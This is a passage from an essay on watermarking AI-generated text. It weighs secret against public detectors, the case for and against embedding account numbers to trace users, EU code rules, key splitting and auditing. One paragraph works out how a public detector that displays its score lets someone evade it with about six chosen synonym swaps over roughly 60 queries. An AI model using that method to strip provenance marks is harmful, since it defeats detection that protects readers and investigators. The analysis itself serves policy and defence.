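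Providers may also fear that a watermark will make their product worse. Many users thought so when Anthropic announced its watermarking plans, but Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported that experts rejected the claim. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, also points to the cost of running a detector and the risk that releasing one reveals proprietary information about the model.

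### Secret and public detectors

A secret detector gives forgers less information, but Phan and colleagues describe it as a trust bottleneck because outside auditors have to rely on the provider's interface or testimony. Defendants in Soviet courts were in a similar position when the KGB's own laboratory had examined the type, though they could at least look at the two sheets of paper and see whether the "к" was chipped on both, while a student accused because of a watermark score has no visible evidence to check.

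A public detector removes some of this dependence, but it also lets people practise against it. In the green-list example, a text of 200 tokens had 140 green ones, and a detector with a threshold of z = 4 stops flagging it at 128. Someone who replaces words without access to the detector would have to change about 32 of them on average. With a detector that displays its score, the same person can try one substitution at a time and keep only the best. Each substitution affects two tests. If both were green, there is a one-in-four chance that a new word turns both red, which removes two green tokens at once. Six such changes are enough:

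140 − 6 × 2 = 128

If the person tries up to four synonyms at each place, finding the six takes about 60 queries. A program could do this in minutes, and a reader would be much less likely to notice six altered words than 32. Reporting only "marked" or "not marked" slows the search, as does limiting the number of queries, but neither prevents it.

As a compromise for text, the EU code lets providers restrict the watermark detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, as long as text detection remains less reliable than other kinds. The police, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups all qualify, and they can test any number of texts for free. Most people who read AI text do not qualify, nor does the author of a leaflet that the police can test. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that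 the law requires clear information for people who are then denied access to the detectors. The criticism is fair, because the Commission approved the code even though its own guidelines require providers to make detection available to the people exposed to the content.

Two measures would help someone accused of using AI. Under the code, a person with access can download a signed result that includes a timestamp and a hash, a short code computed from the exact text submitted. An accused student could insist on seeing this result, and an expert could use the hash to confirm that the university had tested the right version of the essay. The second measure is a zero-knowledge proof, which Phan and colleagues describe as a way to show that a detector ran correctly without revealing its key. Such a proof would stop a provider from inventing a result, but it would not reveal whether the provider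 had drawn one of the bad keys that flag too much human writing.

Each provider's detector finds only that provider's mark, so a thorough search requires asking every provider. Signatories must make this easier by 2 February 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists their options, which include a shared detector, a common way of routing queries, and a publicly readable "signpost" that shows which detector to use. The signpost is the best of these for privacy, because with the others a journalist checking a confidential memo might have to send it to half a dozen AI companies.

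### The case for tracing users

Watermarking text with account numbers would probably help most against fraud. Suppose a swindler posing as a lover sends a victim 20 AI-generated messages of 100 tokens each. The police know that all 20 came from one correspondent, so they could combine them to read the watermark, and 2,000 tokens is ten times what PURA needed in its 36-bit test. The watermark would identify the account even if the swindler gave the victim a false name and the provider had deleted the conversations. The account might be stolen, but its payment and login records would still be useful.

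Numbers could also expose coordinated deception. If 300 articles on 40 supposedly independent news sites carried the same number, readers would have good reason to think that one customer was behind them. A random code that changed every month would connect articles from the same month without naming anyone. The benefit may be modest, though, because, as Srinivasan notes, getting deceptive material in front of people is arguably harder than producing it.

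Threats are the most urgent reason to trace text, but watermarks are least suitable for tracing them. Most threats are short, and two sentences cannot reliably carry a 27-bit account number. Police might use a watermark to catch a stalker who writes long letters, but they would usually do better with the sender's phone number or email address.

Organised criminals also have the most reason to switch to an open-weight model once news of the first convictions spreads. Tracing would then work mainly against careless criminals, but it would still be useful because many swindlers are careless.

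### The case against

A provider would have to mark everyone's text to trace a few people. If it has 100 million accounts and courts order traces of 1,000 of them in a year, it will have numbered 100,000 accounts for each one traced that year. The Lithuanian order of 1973 was just as indiscriminate, which is partly why it was intimidating. A dissident deciding whether to have a chatbot tidy up a leaflet would have to consider both today's government and any later one that might obtain the records.

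Retyping a leaked memo removes the printer's yellow dots but not a watermark, so journalists' sources would lose a protection that many may think they have. If the source had used a chatbot to polish the memo, an exact quotation of any length could lead to the source's account. The newspaper would have to paraphrase everything, and readers could no longer check the original.

Ordinary users could lose their anonymity without any court being involved. Suppose someone uses the same account to write a signed job application and an anonymous post about an illness. Anyone who can read the numbers in the two texts will see that they match, and the application is signed with the person's name. An employer with access to the detector could therefore identify who wrote the post without the provider's customer list.

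A government could also reuse the labelling system for surveillance. To let people know when a machine wrote a text, EU law already requires the marks and the detectors, and the companies that signed the code have agreed to give the police free access. A later law would only need to add an account number to the marks, which is a much smaller step than building the system from nothing. This may never happen, and the Commission's current guidelines favour the opposite approach.

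Supporters of tracing can reply that providers already know their customers and often keep their conversations, so a number would reveal little that a search of the records could not. This is true while the records exist, but the number would also leave a trace after the provider has deleted the conversation and let others connect texts without asking the provider. Both effects defeat the ordinary protections for private correspondence. For a general-purpose chatbot, catching mostly careless offenders does not justify losing those protections.

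### Do the safeguards work?

A mark that identifies only the provider is the best protection, because it contains no account number to extract. But it is hard to confirm that a mark contains no account number. Desyatirikov needed several attempts to find even indirect evidence of Claude's watermark. A similar test could not rule out a hidden account number, because a well-designed payload looks random to anyone without the key. Metadata also raises privacy concerns. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, criticised the second draft of the EU code for leaving the privacy of signed metadata to general data protection law, where the meaning of "personal data" is disputed. Under the final version, signatories who add extra details to the metadata should leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

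Requiring a court order helps only if the court is willing to refuse and the requirement applies early enough. If the police need an order to look up a name but can read the numbers freely, they can already connect a person's anonymous texts with the signed ones. The requirement also does nothing about informal pressure, such as the warnings the KGB gave to 715 people in 1975 without needing a court.

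A court could instead order a provider to mark text from one suspect's account with a separate key, much as it might approve a wiretap. Everyone else's text would carry only the common mark. The detector would have a handful of keys to try, so false matches would be rare. This would work only on text the suspect generates after the order, and only when the police already have a suspect, though the KGB's files on Lithuania show that they often do.

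Splitting a key means that no single body can use it. The provider needs the watermark key for every token, so that one has to stay whole, but it could encrypt the list that links numbers to customers and divide the key to the list. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To divide a secret number s among three holders so that any two can recover it, choose a random number a and a prime number p larger than s, and give holder x the share

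f(x) = s + ax (mod p)

where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Take p = 11, s = 7 and a = 4. The court, as holder 1, gets 0. The regulator gets 4 and the provider 8. The court and the regulator can subtract their shares to find that a is 4, and then work back to s = 7. A holder acting alone learns nothing, because every possible value of s fits a single share for some value of a. Real keys use far larger numbers.

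The mathematics of splitting the key is sound, but the protection depends on who holds the shares. The Soviet state could have given one share each to the KGB, the prosecutor and the party, and any two of them would have cooperated. Splitting the key also protects only the stored list. When a customer sends a prompt, the provider's software needs both the account and the number to put in the text, and a dishonest provider could copy them then.

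Keeping data only briefly limits what anyone can obtain later. Under the EU code, a provider must delete a text submitted to its detector as soon as the test ends. Storing the model's output is optional, though the first draft required it "where necessary", according to Freshfields. Signatories who store output must give users control over what is stored and for how long, but the code does not set a number of days. Stored text without account details could be used to confirm that a model had written something without revealing who asked for it.

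A court can override a deletion policy, however. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The duty lasted until late September. None of the affected users had done anything to prompt the order. A number embedded in the text also lasts as long as the text does, whatever the retention rules, so a provider that used account numbers would have to delete its customer list as well to prevent tracing.

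A provider that replaces its watermark key must keep the old one to test older text. Under the EU code, a provider that closes down without a successor must hand its detection system to the authorities. This keeps old marks readable, but it may also give a state agency the key, which would let it forge the mark. The agency could then falsely attribute a text to the defunct company's model or, if the mark contained account numbers, incriminate a particular customer.

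Auditors could check much of this if they can see more than test results. Signatories to the EU code must document how they comply and give regulators access to their marking and detection systems on a reasoned request. But signatories test their own systems, mostly against internal benchmarks, and do not have to involve outside experts. The code also sets no maximum false-positive rate.

To check whether a watermark contains account numbers, an auditor could run the provider's software twice with the same prompt and the same random numbers, changing only the account. If the outputs differ, the account has affected the choice of words, and the provider should have to explain why. The auditor would need to test the software that customers use and repeat the test unannounced, since a provider could install a different version after passing.
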